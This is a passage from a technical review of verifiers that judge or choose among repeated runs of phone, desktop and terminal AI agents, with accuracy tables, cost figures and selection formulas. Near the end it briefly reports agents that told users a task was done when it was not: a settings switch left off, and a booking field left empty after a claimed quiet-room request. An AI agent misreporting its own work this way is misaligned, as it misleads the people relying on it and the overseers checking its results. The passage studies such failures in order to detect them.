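1. The model assigns the instruction to one of eight kinds of task, such as answering a question, editing an item or sending a message.
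2. The system retrieves general criteria for that kind of task, including common pitfalls. For deletions, one pitfall is accepting a run that removed one item when the user asked to remove them all.
3. The model adds up to two specific checks, each based on explicit wording in the instruction. It can also add none.
4. The system selects up to ten screenshots, including the first, the last and those around important actions such as typing or submitting.
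5. The model reads the criteria and the screenshots and accepts or rejects the run.

In one example, the user wants "Hello, World!" at the top of a note, and the agent types it below the existing text. ZeroGUI and OS-Themis both accepted this run. AdaptRubric rejected it when the model had both the general criteria and the specific check, but accepted it with only one of them. Li and colleagues had used the same request to illustrate OS-Themis, which caught the mistake that time after the reviewer asked questions. A single example is therefore weak evidence for any of these designs.

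In a larger test of 1,409 runs, AdaptRubric was most accurate when it used both sets of criteria. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.9% without the specific checks, 85.2% without the general criteria and 81.5% without either.

### What each verifier gained

Xiong and colleagues tested early stopping with up to seven runs, and best-of-eight selection. The verdicts are only yes or no, so several of the eight runs often tie, and the system then picks the last of the tied runs.

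The study reports accuracy and false-positive rates, which are enough to calculate recall. For example, OS-Themis wrongly accepted 10.81% of the 546 failed runs, or 59, and correctly rejected the other 487. Its accuracy of 75.75% across all 1,130 runs means 856 correct verdicts, so it correctly accepted 369 of the 584 successful runs, a recall of 63.2%.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Gain, early stopping over 7 runs | Gain, best-of-8 |
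| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS-Themis | 75.8% | 63.2% | 10.8% | 2.15 points | 7.97 points |
| DigiRL | 80.8% | 84.1% | 22.7% | 7.46 points | 7.97 points |
| ZeroGUI | 86.6% | 88.4% | 15.4% | 10.11 points | 12.39 points |
| AdaptRubric | 88.1% | 87.5% | 11.2% | 11.88 points | 13.28 points |

The gains are relative to picking one of the same runs at random, which succeeds 52.7% of the time with seven runs and 52.2% with eight. At least one of the first seven runs succeeded on 69.9% of the tasks, so early stopping could gain at most about 17 points. AdaptRubric achieved 69% of that gain and OS-Themis about an eighth.

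OS-Themis gained the least under early stopping, despite having the lowest false-positive rate. It rejected 215 good runs, and after each rejection the system moves on to another run, which may be a failure that OS-Themis accepts. If OS-Themis rejects every run, the system keeps the seventh, regardless of quality.

But low recall should not reduce the number of solved tasks this much if the wrong rejections are spread evenly across tasks. Acceptance by OS-Themis multiplies the odds that a run succeeded by 5.8 (its recall divided by its false-positive rate), compared with 5.7 for ZeroGUI. At its average acceptance rate, OS-Themis would reject all seven runs only about 3% of the time. The two verifiers should therefore have done about equally well, yet the agent solved 71 tasks with ZeroGUI and 62 with OS-Themis. The most likely explanation is that OS-Themis tends to reject every successful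 run on certain tasks, so trying those tasks again does not help.

Chance also affected the results. If a verifier only accepts or rejects runs, the first and last runs it accepts should succeed equally often on average. With OS-Themis, the system solved 62 tasks when it kept the first accepted run of seven and 68 when it kept the last accepted run of eight. The extra run explains little of that difference, so most of it probably comes from the order in which the runs happened to occur.

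The same kind of luck may explain why DigiRL's best-of-N success rate fell as the number of candidates rose from four to six. With six candidates, the tie rule often makes the system keep the fifth or sixth run in place of an earlier one that DigiRL also accepted, which can raise or lower the success rate. Xiong's team suggest instead that longer visual contexts are harder to judge, but the verifier judges each run separately, so extra candidates don't make its input longer. A real decline is also possible if DigiRL accepts failures more readily than successes on some tasks, and its high false-positive rate makes this more likely than with the other verifiers. One shuffle of 113 tasks is not enough to tell whether the decline is real.

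### How well the formula predicts the results

These figures allow a test of the earlier formula for early stopping. For AdaptRubric, the success rate per run over the first seven runs is $p = 0.527$, recall is $t = 0.875$ and the false-positive rate is $f = 0.112$. The chance of accepting any one run is then $q = 0.514$. The formula gives a limit of 0.897 and a success rate of 0.892 after seven runs.

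AdaptRubric's actual success rate was 64.6%. The formula predicted a rate above 69.9%, the highest any verifier could have achieved with these runs. The first row of predictions shows that the formula is just as far off for the other three.

| Early stopping over 7 runs | OS-Themis | DigiRL | ZeroGUI | AdaptRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted, same success rate for every task | 84.8% | 80.3% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
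| Predicted, formula applied only to mixed-outcome tasks | 65.7% | 63.7% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Predicted, mixed-outcome tasks split by difficulty | about 63% | about 61% | about 63% | about 65% |
| Observed | 54.9% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 64.6% |

Most of the error comes from treating every task as equally hard. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task will almost always succeed at least once in seven runs. Here, all ten runs failed on 32 tasks and all ten succeeded on another 29. The formula is needed only for the remaining 52 tasks, where 294 of 520 runs (56.5%) succeeded. For AdaptRubric, it predicts success on 90.8% of these, or about 47 tasks. Adding the 29 tasks where every run succeeded gives a predicted total of about 76 of 113, or 67.4%.

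The 52 mixed-outcome tasks also differ greatly from one another. On 16, only the larger model succeeded, so at most two of the ten runs were successful. On 15, the smaller model succeeded every time and the larger one failed at least once. On the other 21, the smaller model's own results varied. Reasonable estimates of the success rates in these groups are 17%, 83% and 68%, respectively. With these rates, and allowing for the pool of only ten runs per task, AdaptRubric should solve about 60% of the 16 hard tasks and more than 90% of the others. That brings its predicted success rate to about 65%. Other ways of dividing the larger model's successes among the groups are also consistent with the published counts, but they change the predictions by no more than about two points.

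The final predictions for DigiRL, ZeroGUI and AdaptRubric are within about a point of the results, so the formula works reasonably well here when given separate success rates for easy and hard tasks. A developer who knows only the average success rate cannot use it to predict the gain.

OS-Themis still falls about eight points short, or roughly nine tasks. Repeated errors could explain part of the gap. In the extreme case, where OS-Themis accepts either all or none of the good runs on each task, the same average recall gives a predicted success rate of about 59%. The remaining four points could be chance, since its best-of-eight result was 60.2%, or OS-Themis may be less accurate on mixed-outcome tasks than on the rest.

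Other studies have measured repeated errors directly. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model write eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and checked them with automatic rules. The checker's errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey statistics, eight verdicts with that correlation carry as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones:

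$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

Xin points out that this figure mixes two effects. If some problems are harder to check, errors will cluster on them even when the checker judges each answer independently. The same ambiguity applies to OS-Themis. Whichever effect is responsible, further attempts at the affected tasks help less than the average error rates suggest.

An overall accuracy figure can also overstate how well a verifier chooses among attempts at the same task, because it includes credit for telling easy tasks from hard ones. In the coding-agent data that Iyengar analysed, a random successful run outscored a random failed one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks. When both came from the same task, as they do when choosing among repeated attempts, the figure was only 75%.

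### How far to trust the ranking

With AdaptRubric, the agent solved 73 tasks using early stopping and 74 using best-of-eight, compared with 71 and 73 with ZeroGUI. This lead is small enough that a different shuffle could reverse the order. The study gives much stronger evidence that both verifiers are more useful than DigiRL, which has a higher false-positive rate.

AdaptRubric also had preparation that the other three verifiers lacked. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AdaptRubric's general criteria after studying labelled runs from two phone benchmarks, including 116 runs from AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks. However, the runs came from a different agent, and the criteria cover broad kinds of task rather than individual tasks.

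Even if a verifier recognised the larger of the two models by its style and favoured its runs, this probably had little effect. The larger model succeeded on 52.7% of its runs and the smaller one on 51.4%, so always choosing the larger model would have gained about one point. Favouring it would have helped on the 16 tasks that only the larger model solved and hurt on the 15 where the smaller one never failed.

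Li and colleagues had earlier found the opposite ranking. They gave phone agents up to three attempts at each AndroidWorld task and used Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge model for every verifier. OS-Themis raised the success rate by 8.6 points for a four-billion-parameter agent and 5.8 for an eight-billion-parameter one, much more than DigiRL or ZeroGUI did. The difference in judge models probably explains part of the reversal, since OS-Themis relies more heavily on the judge model than a single-prompt verifier does. On a larger set of runs, OS-Themis's recall was 64.1% with Qwen3-VL-32B, the model used in the selection study, and 82.7% with Qwen3-VL-235B.

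### The same verifiers on five platforms

That larger set is OGRBench, which Li and colleagues built from runs on Ubuntu, Android, Windows, macOS and the web. It has 1,409 runs by several families of agents, more than half of them on Ubuntu. The original benchmarks' checkers labeled each run as a success or failure. About half the runs succeeded, but only 16 of the 77 on macOS did, because agents rarely complete those tasks.

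Xiong and colleagues tested the four verifiers on OGRBench with a limit of ten screenshots per run. The accuracy, precision and recall below are averages over six Qwen judge models, and the costs are for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Model calls per run | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DigiRL | 81.8% | 78.4% | 88.3% | 1 | 17,000 |
| ZeroGUI | 84.3% | 84.1% | 84.6% | 4 | 71,000 |
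| OS-Themis | 82.5% | 88.1% | 74.9% | 15 | 173,000 |
| AdaptRubric | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3 | 19,000 |

AdaptRubric was the most accurate on average and cost little more than DigiRL. Its advantage over ZeroGUI came mainly from phone and web tasks and was much smaller on the three desktop systems.

The choice of judge model affected accuracy more than the choice between these designs. OS-Themis was 75.5% accurate with the smallest Qwen model and 89.7% accurate with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 88.3% for AdaptRubric with the latter model. AdaptRubric's accuracy varied less, from 84.0% to 88.3%, so it is the safer choice with a small model. A developer using a stronger model would have to test both designs.

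The number of screenshots also had a large effect. Li and colleagues had shown ZeroGUI only the last two screenshots of each run, although its designers intended it to see them all. Xiong's team tested both settings with eight judge models, and ZeroGUI's average accuracy rose from 79.1% with two screenshots to 85.0% with ten. The true improvement may be slightly larger, because one judge model's results are identical in both settings to the last decimal on every platform, which looks like a copying error. Without that model, average accuracy rises from 78.3% to 85.0%.

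In Li and colleagues' comparison, ZeroGUI had used two screenshots and trailed OS-Themis by almost eight points. With ten screenshots and a somewhat different set of judge models, it led by more than two points. The ten-screenshot limit had little effect on OS-Themis, whose accuracy with Qwen3-VL-235B was 87.1%, compared with 88.0% in the original test.

The extra screenshots raised ZeroGUI's recall from 70.7% to 84.9% and left its precision at 84.9%. Under the simple formula, this is a minor benefit, because the limit for many runs depends only on precision. The results for OS-Themis suggest that higher recall could matter more. If a verifier rejects a good run because the decisive screen is missing from its input, it may reject every good run of that task for the same reason, in which case more runs will not help.

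## Comparing runs with one another: desktop and terminal tasks

The verifiers in the phone study judged each run separately, so several runs of a task often received the same verdict, and the system picked among them by their position in the list. A verifier can instead compare several runs of the same task and choose the best one. It then only has to identify which run came closest to success, without an exact definition of success.

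Suppose an agent adds up a column of expenses in two runs and misses the last row in one of them. Each run looks complete on its own. Comparing them shows that the totals differ, so at least one is wrong, and the verifier can look for the error there.

*TRACE* (2026) applies this idea to agents that answer questions by searching the web. Its selector reads the finished runs together and uses the connections between the evidence they found. On one group of questions, choosing from eight runs came within 0.4 percentage points of a majority vote over 64 runs. Desktop tasks rarely allow a majority vote because the result is usually a changed file or setting rather than a short answer.

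Comparison also has drawbacks. The verifier can't choose until several runs have finished, so the method doesn't suit early stopping. The verifier picks a winner even when every run has failed, so a developer who wants to withhold bad results needs a separate yes-or-no verdict on the winner. The input is long, since ten desktop runs can contain hundreds of screenshots.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that, in tests with research agents, judges were less accurate at finding one sound run among several flawed ones than at telling a sound run from a single flawed one. Accuracy dropped most when the judges had to compare long records of the agents' work. Part of the drop comes from having more candidates. A random guess is right half the time with two candidates, but only 13% to 20% of the time in the larger sets, which had four to seven flawed runs each. A judge that prefers the sound run to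 any one flawed run 90% of the time would prefer it to all five flawed runs in a set only 59% of the time, if its errors were independent.

### Behavior Judge

Behavior Judge makes the comparison manageable by turning each desktop run into a short written account. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues released it in October 2025 as Behavior Best-of-N and renamed it when they revised their paper in February 2026.

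1. Run the agent N times, each time on a separate copy of the starting state.
2. For every action, show a vision-language model the screenshots from before and after, and have it write down what changed.
3. Put these facts in order to form a narrative of the run.
4. Give a model the user's request and all N narratives in one prompt, as a multiple-choice question.
5. Keep the run that the model chooses.

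One fact might be that clicking "OK" closed a dialog box and that the selected cells now show two decimal places. Ten narratives fit into a single prompt much more easily than all the screenshots would.

The prompt for step 4 contains rules for judging the runs. For example, the agent should preserve a spreadsheet's layout, close any windows it opened and stay on the website where the request began. If no run satisfies the request but one agent reported that the task was impossible, the judge should choose that run. Some of the rules, such as the one about closing Chrome's settings tab, seem to reflect OSWorld's requirements. A developer with other kinds of tasks would need to rewrite those rules.

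The judge must also cite the narratives in its reasoning. When this requirement was added, success rose from 69.0% to 69.9% with ten GPT-5 runs and from 59.1% to 60.2% with ten GPT-5 Mini runs, but gains this small could be due to chance.

The researchers also tried comparing the runs two at a time. The judge compared the first two, then compared the winner with the third, and so on. This did worse than the single multiple-choice question for every number of runs they tested, from two to five. With four runs, successive comparisons reached 63.7% and the single question 68.0%. In successive comparisons, one wrong decision permanently eliminates a good run. They also use more computation, since choosing among ten runs takes nine calls with 18 narratives in total, while the single question takes one call with ten narratives.

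### Results on desktops and phones

These experiments used Agent S3, which can either operate the screen or hand work to a coding agent that edits files directly. With GPT-5, it completed an average of 62.6% of OSWorld tasks in a single run. Choosing from ten runs raised this to 69.9%. This 7.3-point improvement is much larger than the gain of about two points that GTA1 got on OSWorld by choosing single steps, although the agents differ.

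A pool of ten runs by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6%. Simular (2025), the company behind the agent, announced this as the first result above the human baseline of 72.36%, a margin of less than one task out of 361.

Other developers soon passed 72.6% without selection. According to Yutori, an agent from Lenovo built on the same Opus 4.5 reached 74.5% in a single run in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. Improving the agent raised the score more than making ten runs had. A developer can do both, but these results don't measure how much selection would add to the newer agents.

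Gains on other systems were similar or smaller, with only three runs per task.

| Benchmark | Step limit | One GPT-5 run | Best of three | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WindowsAgentArena | 50 | 49.0% | 54.1% | 5.1 points |
| WindowsAgentArena | 100 | 50.2% | 56.6% | 6.4 points |
| AndroidWorld | not stated | 68.1% | 71.6% | 3.5 points |

The Android gain amounts to four more tasks out of 116. The Windows results are stronger evidence, and they also suggest dividing a fixed number of steps among several runs instead of using them all in one. Doubling the step limit for one run added only 1.2 points, while making three runs of up to 50 steps added 5.1.

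On OSWorld, Gonzalez-Pumariega's team varied how they divided a total number of steps among runs. When the total was small, a single run did best, because splitting the steps left each run with too few to finish. With 200 steps in total, four runs of up to 50 steps did 4.25 points better than a single run of up to 100. With 1,000 steps, five times as many, ten runs of up to 100 gained 6.38 points, about two points more.

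### Against a verifier that scores runs separately

The researchers also compared Behavior Judge with WebJudge, a prompted verifier that *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) introduced to measure how often web agents succeed. WebJudge first lists the key requirements in the instruction, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant. Finally, it gives a verdict based on the requirements, those screenshots and the agent's actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge model, WebJudge's verdicts agreed with human reviewers on 85.7% of web runs.

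WebJudge normally outputs only "success" or "failure", so Gonzalez-Pumariega's team modified it to rank each run independently. They gave WebJudge and Behavior Judge the same ten runs by GPT-5 Mini on each OSWorld task. WebJudge's choices succeeded on 50.4% of the tasks and Behavior Judge's on 60.2%. WebJudge did little better than picking a run at random. Its success rate rose slightly as the number of runs increased to about four, then levelled off and had fallen by the time there were ten runs.

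The two verifiers also received different descriptions of the runs, so comparing runs may not explain the whole gap. In a separate test on ten GPT-5 Mini runs, the team kept the comparison and changed only the descriptions.

| What the judge compares | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Summary of each run in three to six sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
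| Narrative of what each action changed | 60.2% |

Comparing plain screenshots gave 56.0%, still 5.6 points above WebJudge, and the narratives added another 4.2 points. Comparison probably accounts for at least half the gap, though the split is inexact because WebJudge chooses its screenshots differently.

The captions did worse than the narratives because each caption describes a single screen. A caption can mention that a menu is open without recording that the last click opened it. The summaries did worst, probably because they are only a few sentences long and leave out the small details that separate a success from a near miss.

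A better separate verifier might also close some of the gap. *WebRetriever* (2026) introduced one called NavEval, whose verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 97.0% of runs by three web agents, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. NavEval used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and read the requests that a web page sends to its server, which can show, for example, that the agent applied a search filter. Many desktop tasks, such as formatting a document, produce no such record.

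### How often the judge chose correctly

GPT-5 ran each of the 361 OSWorld tasks ten times, and 159 of the tasks had mixed outcomes. Behavior Judge chose a successful run on 78.4% of those 159 tasks, according to the benchmark checkers.

To interpret that figure, we need to know how often a random choice would have been right. The published averages are enough to work this out. Selection raised the overall success rate from 62.6% to 69.9%, and the whole gain must have come from the mixed-outcome tasks. Spread over those 159 tasks instead of all 361, the gain of 7.3 points becomes 16.6. A random choice would therefore have been right on about 62% of them:

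$$78.4\% - \frac{361}{159}\,(69.9\% - 62.6\%) \approx 61.8\%$$

A perfect judge would have gained 38 points on these tasks, so Behavior Judge achieved about 43% of the possible improvement. Random choice does well because on many mixed-outcome tasks, more attempts succeed than fail.

The researchers then examined the 35 tasks on which the checker had marked the judge's choice as a failure, and judged the chosen run acceptable on 23 of them. This raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. Checkers do make such mistakes, often because they accept only one way of doing the task. But the review covered only choices marked as failures, so it could only raise the score. The other runs were not reviewed, and a full review would probably have raised the score of a random choice too, so 92.8% and 62% are not comparable.

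Eight of the 12 remaining mistakes came from errors in the narratives. In one, the user wanted more vibrant colors in a photo, and the agent set the vibrancy to −17. The model that wrote the narrative missed the minus sign and recorded an increase to 17, so the judge received false information. Zooming in on the screenshot did little to prevent such mistakes.

The other four involved the coding agent, and one of them shows that this kind of verifier can favor a run because it has more actions to report. The task was to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", and the coding agent made the change in both runs. In the first run, Agent S3 checked the result and finished. In the second, it didn't notice the change and started doing the task again on the screen. The judge chose the second run, whose narrative described many reasonable-looking actions, over the first, whose narrative was short.

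### Paying for a better judge

A GPT-5 run cost an average of $0.72 per task. Writing narratives cost $0.11, and comparing ten of them cost $0.03. If the $0.11 covers one run, ten runs with selection cost about $8.33, more than 11 times as much as a single run. Most of that, $7.20, is for the runs themselves.

The median GPT-5 run took about ten minutes. Writing the narratives took a median of another four and a half minutes, and the comparison took just under one minute. A developer could avoid most of the added wait by writing the facts while the agent works. The researchers wrote the facts afterwards so they could time each part separately.

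Because judging takes little compute, the team paired a strong judge with a weaker agent. They ran Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, ten times on each OSWorld task, and it succeeded on 33.3% of its runs. They then varied which model wrote the narratives and which compared them.

| Model that writes the narratives | Model that compares them | Success rate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.9% | 7.6 points |
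| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-30B | 44.7% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 49.4% | 16.1 points |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% | 18.2 points |

This experiment separates the effect of the verifier's accuracy from that of the number of runs unusually well, because the runs stayed the same. Replacing the judge models more than doubled the gain. Most of the improvement came from the model that made the comparison, which was also the cheaper part of judging in the GPT-5 experiment. A developer who can afford a strong model for only one part should use it for the comparison.

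However, even when GPT-5 chose the best of ten Qwen runs, the chosen run succeeded less often than a single GPT-5 run, which averaged 62.6%. Choosing from ten GPT-5 Mini runs also fell short of that, at 60.2%. Whether it is worth running a weaker agent repeatedly depends on how much cheaper its runs are.

### Mixing agents

The phone study found that a second model can succeed on tasks the first always fails. Gonzalez-Pumariega's team tested this on OSWorld with four runs per task, either all from one model or split equally among two or four.

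| Models | Success rate after selection | Coverage | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | 57.0% | 68.2% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 74.7% | 8.2 points |
| Gemini 3 | 67.7% | 74.3% | 6.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 64.9% | 74.1% | 9.2 points |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 | 67.3% | 78.5% | 11.2 points |
| Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 7.6 points |
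| GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | 71.6% | 79.1% | 7.5 points |
| All four | 68.4% | 80.5% | 12.1 points |

Using all four models gave the highest coverage, 80.5%, but the judge's choices succeeded on only 68.4% of the tasks. With four runs by Opus 4.5 alone, coverage was 74.5%, but the judge's choices succeeded slightly more often, on 69.9% of the tasks. The difference between the success rates is about five tasks and could be chance, but the extra six points of coverage brought no visible benefit.

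The likely reason is that the mixture replaced three good Opus runs with runs by models that succeed less often. A careless choice will probably succeed when three of the four runs are good, but the judge has to identify the good run when there is only one. Adding a weaker model can therefore raise coverage while making selection harder.

The best mixture was GPT-5 with Opus 4.5, which scored 71.6% with four runs. Single runs of these models averaged 62.6% and 66.0%, or 64.3% combined, so selection gained 7.3 points. Four runs of either model alone gained only 3.9 points. The mixture gained as much from four runs as GPT-5 alone gained from ten. Expanding the mixture to ten runs added one more point.

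These figures are rough, since Yutori reports a standard deviation of 1.5 points across single GPT-5 runs of the whole benchmark. But the results favor choosing two strong models that succeed on different tasks over including as many models as possible.

### Breaking ties with token probabilities

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares runs, mainly on terminal tasks, using a general model without extra training. The model reads two runs at a time and scores both on a 20-point scale, so each score can reflect what the other run did.

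Language models often give two runs the same score. When a prompted judge gave ordinary scores to pairs of terminal runs, 27% of the pairs tied. If the system breaks those ties at random, the judge doesn't help it choose between the tied runs.

A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one. An ordinary judge keeps only the most likely score and discards the other probabilities. LLM-as-a-Verifier averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

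Suppose the model gives run A a 60% chance of scoring 18 and a 40% chance of 20, and run B a 60% chance of 18 and a 40% chance of 12. An ordinary judge would give both runs 18. The weighted averages are 18.8 for A and 15.6 for B, so A wins.

The full score also averages over repeated evaluations and separate criteria. If $P_{c,m}(g)$ is the probability that the model gives score $g$ under criterion $c$ in evaluation $m$, the score is

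$$S = \frac{1}{CM}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{g=1}^{20} g\,P_{c,m}(g)$$

where $C$ is the number of criteria and $M$ the number of evaluations. In practice the scale uses letters instead of numbers, which makes it possible to read the probability of each level.

One task shows this method's value and limits. The agent had to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. In the successful run, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the faster query's. In the failed run, it stopped waiting, made a modified copy of the database and tested the original query there. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verifier, identified this flaw but described it as minor. Kwok and colleagues had the verifier score this pair of runs 100 times.

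| Scoring method | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single score from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Weighted average, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Weighted average, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The ordinary judge never preferred the failed run outright. With ties broken at random, it would have chosen correctly about 56% of the time. Weighted averages raised this to 69% with five levels and 77% with 20. They removed all the ties but turned some of them into errors.

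### Three ways to improve the score

The researchers measured accuracy by pairing a successful and a failed terminal run from the same task and counting how often the verifier gave the successful run the higher score. This measures how well the verifier selects runs more directly than agreement with a label does.

Reading the probabilities of 20 score levels instead of one raised pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Much of this gain probably came from removing ties, because the average gap between the two scores, divided by its standard deviation, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps followed a bell curve, that change would add less than one percentage point of accuracy.

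Selection improves less than pairwise accuracy does. With two runs, the earlier formula gives a gain of $p(1-p)(2A-1)$, where $A$ is now the pairwise accuracy. For an agent that succeeds half the time, raising $A$ from 73.1% to 77.5% increases the gain from 11.6 to 13.8 points.

Repeating the evaluation 16 times and averaging the results raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The improvement slowed as the number of repetitions grew, because the verifier repeated some of its errors. Both experiments ended at about the same accuracy, probably because they ended with the same settings, so their gains shouldn't be added together.

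Averaging 16 scores from an ordinary judge also cut its tie rate from 27% to 5.5%. But a single evaluation using token probabilities was about as accurate as that average and cost much less.

The third improvement is to ask about separate criteria, because with a single broad question the model may concentrate on whichever aspect stands out most in the prompt. For terminal tasks, the verifier checks whether the run met every requirement in the instruction, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs show any errors. Accuracy was 75.2% to 76.4% with each criterion alone and 78.3% with all three averaged.

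A stronger model's reasoning helped more than any of these. GPT-5.5's token probabilities aren't available, so Kwok and colleagues had it write an analysis of the two runs and gave the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored the runs. A single evaluation was then right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.7% for Gemini alone and 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores. Repeating the combined procedure 16 times added 1.1 points, less than the gain from GPT-5.5's analysis. Good reasoning and fine-grained scoring evidently complement each other.

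### A tournament that skips most pairs

Comparing every pair of $N$ runs takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 10 for five runs but 190 for 20. Each comparison also takes a lot of computation. In the main experiments, Kwok and colleagues scored each pair 24 times, eight times on each of three criteria.

Their tournament reduces the number of comparisons by concentrating on the most promising runs.

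1. Arrange the runs in a random circle and compare each with its two neighbors. Every run appears once as the first of a pair and once as the second, which offsets any preference the model has for one position.
2. Choose the $k$ runs with the best average results as pivots.
3. Compare every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Keep the run with the best average over all its comparisons.

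A win is not all or nothing. After rescaling the scores to lie between 0 and 1, the tournament gives run A this share of a point and run B the rest:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}}$$

Two runs with equal scores each get half a point. The largest possible difference gives the winner only 0.73 points, so a single mistaken comparison has limited influence. Averaging is necessary because pivots take part in more comparisons than other runs.

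The number of comparisons is at most

$$N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With 20 runs and three pivots, the algorithm needs 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair needs 190. It skips pairs it has already compared in the circle, which reduces the total to between 68 and 70. Five runs form only ten pairs, so there are few comparisons to save.

Kwok and colleagues tested this with 20 runs on each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. The comparison includes V1, an earlier method that also compares runs in pairs.

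| Method | Total comparisons | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run, no selection | 0 | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| Tournament, 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Tournament, 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| V1, best result | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| Tournament, 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Using three pivots came within about one point of comparing every pair, with 36% as many comparisons. The differences between methods are small compared with the gain they all achieved. At its smallest budget, V1 achieved about 80% of the full gain with 11% of the comparisons. A developer should probably start with a few comparisons and spend any remaining money on a better verifier.

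### What comparison gained on terminal tasks

The highest result came from five GPT-5.5 runs on each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. A single run succeeded 83.1% of the time, while LLM-as-a-Verifier chose a successful run on 86.5% of tasks. At least one of the five runs succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, so the verifier gained about three tasks out of 89, just over a third of the possible improvement. Terminal-Bench has since moved to version 4.0, with different tasks and time limits, so the 86.5% can't be compared with current scores.

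Kwok and colleagues also report coverage of 98.9%, or all but one task, for the pooled runs of every agent on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The verifier had only GPT-5.5's five runs to choose from, so better selection could have closed only 5.6 points of the gap between 86.5% and 98.9%. Closing the other 6.8 points would have required different runs.

A verifier may not be able to make good use of such a varied pool. In a test on SWE-bench Verified with one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, the average success rate was 76.1% and coverage was 84.4%, but the runs the verifier chose succeeded only 78.2% of the time. That is 1.4 points better than using Opus 4.5 alone, and it took two more runs per task. As in the OSWorld mixtures, most of the added coverage went unused.

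Results with two other terminal agents are harder to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.6 in the Terminus-Kira framework, selection from five runs reached 79.4%, compared with an official single-run score of 74.7%. For GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus-2, the reported 71.2% is listed only beside other models' single-run scores, so we can't tell from it how much selection helped.

Kwok and colleagues also compared their method directly with separate scoring, on software issues from SWE-bench Lite and on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

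| Method | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Each attempt scored separately | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Pairs compared, V1 | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| Pairs compared, LLM-as-a-Verifier | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

Separate scoring achieved 54% to 65% of LLM-as-a-Verifier's gain with half as many verifier calls. It did much better than WebJudge did on OSWorld. Part of LLM-as-a-Verifier's remaining advantage comes from its finer scores rather than from comparing runs. On the software issues, V1 used three times as many calls as separate scoring but gained only 1.3 points over it. For code, at least, a developer who needs early stopping can score runs separately and still keep most of the benefit.

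## Verifiers that inspect the result themselves

Most of the verifiers described so far judge a run from its recording, which doesn't always show whether the task succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed, and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success, but the switch was still off, which the screenshots didn't show.

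Other recordings have similar gaps. An agent may save a file without reopening it, or edit a long list when only the top is on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds checkable desktop tasks, notes that applications often store the facts needed to check a task where screenshots don't show them. The agent's own report can't supply the missing evidence. In an example from *ThinkingBox* (2026), a Microsoft blog post, an agent told a traveler that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the special-requests field in the booking was empty.

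A verifier can avoid this problem by acting after the run has ended, for example by opening the folder, scrolling to the end of the list or reading the setting. This also helps when the evidence is in the recording but hard to see. That may be the more common case, since missing evidence caused very few of the mistakes examined in *CUARewardBench*.

### Sending a second agent to look

Dai and colleagues designed ProRe, the phone verifier whose Lemma 1 was corrected earlier, around this kind of inspection. It combines a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main tests, with a phone agent that carries out the inspection. The agent is usually V-Droid, which scores every available action on the screen.

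1. The general model reads the user's request and works out what should be true if the task succeeded.
2. It writes a checking task of at most 20 words, such as finding a certain contact's phone number.
3. After the original run ends, the phone agent carries out the checking task on the same phone. It may take no more steps than the original run did.
4. A model turns both runs into short claims, each with the numbers of the steps that support it.
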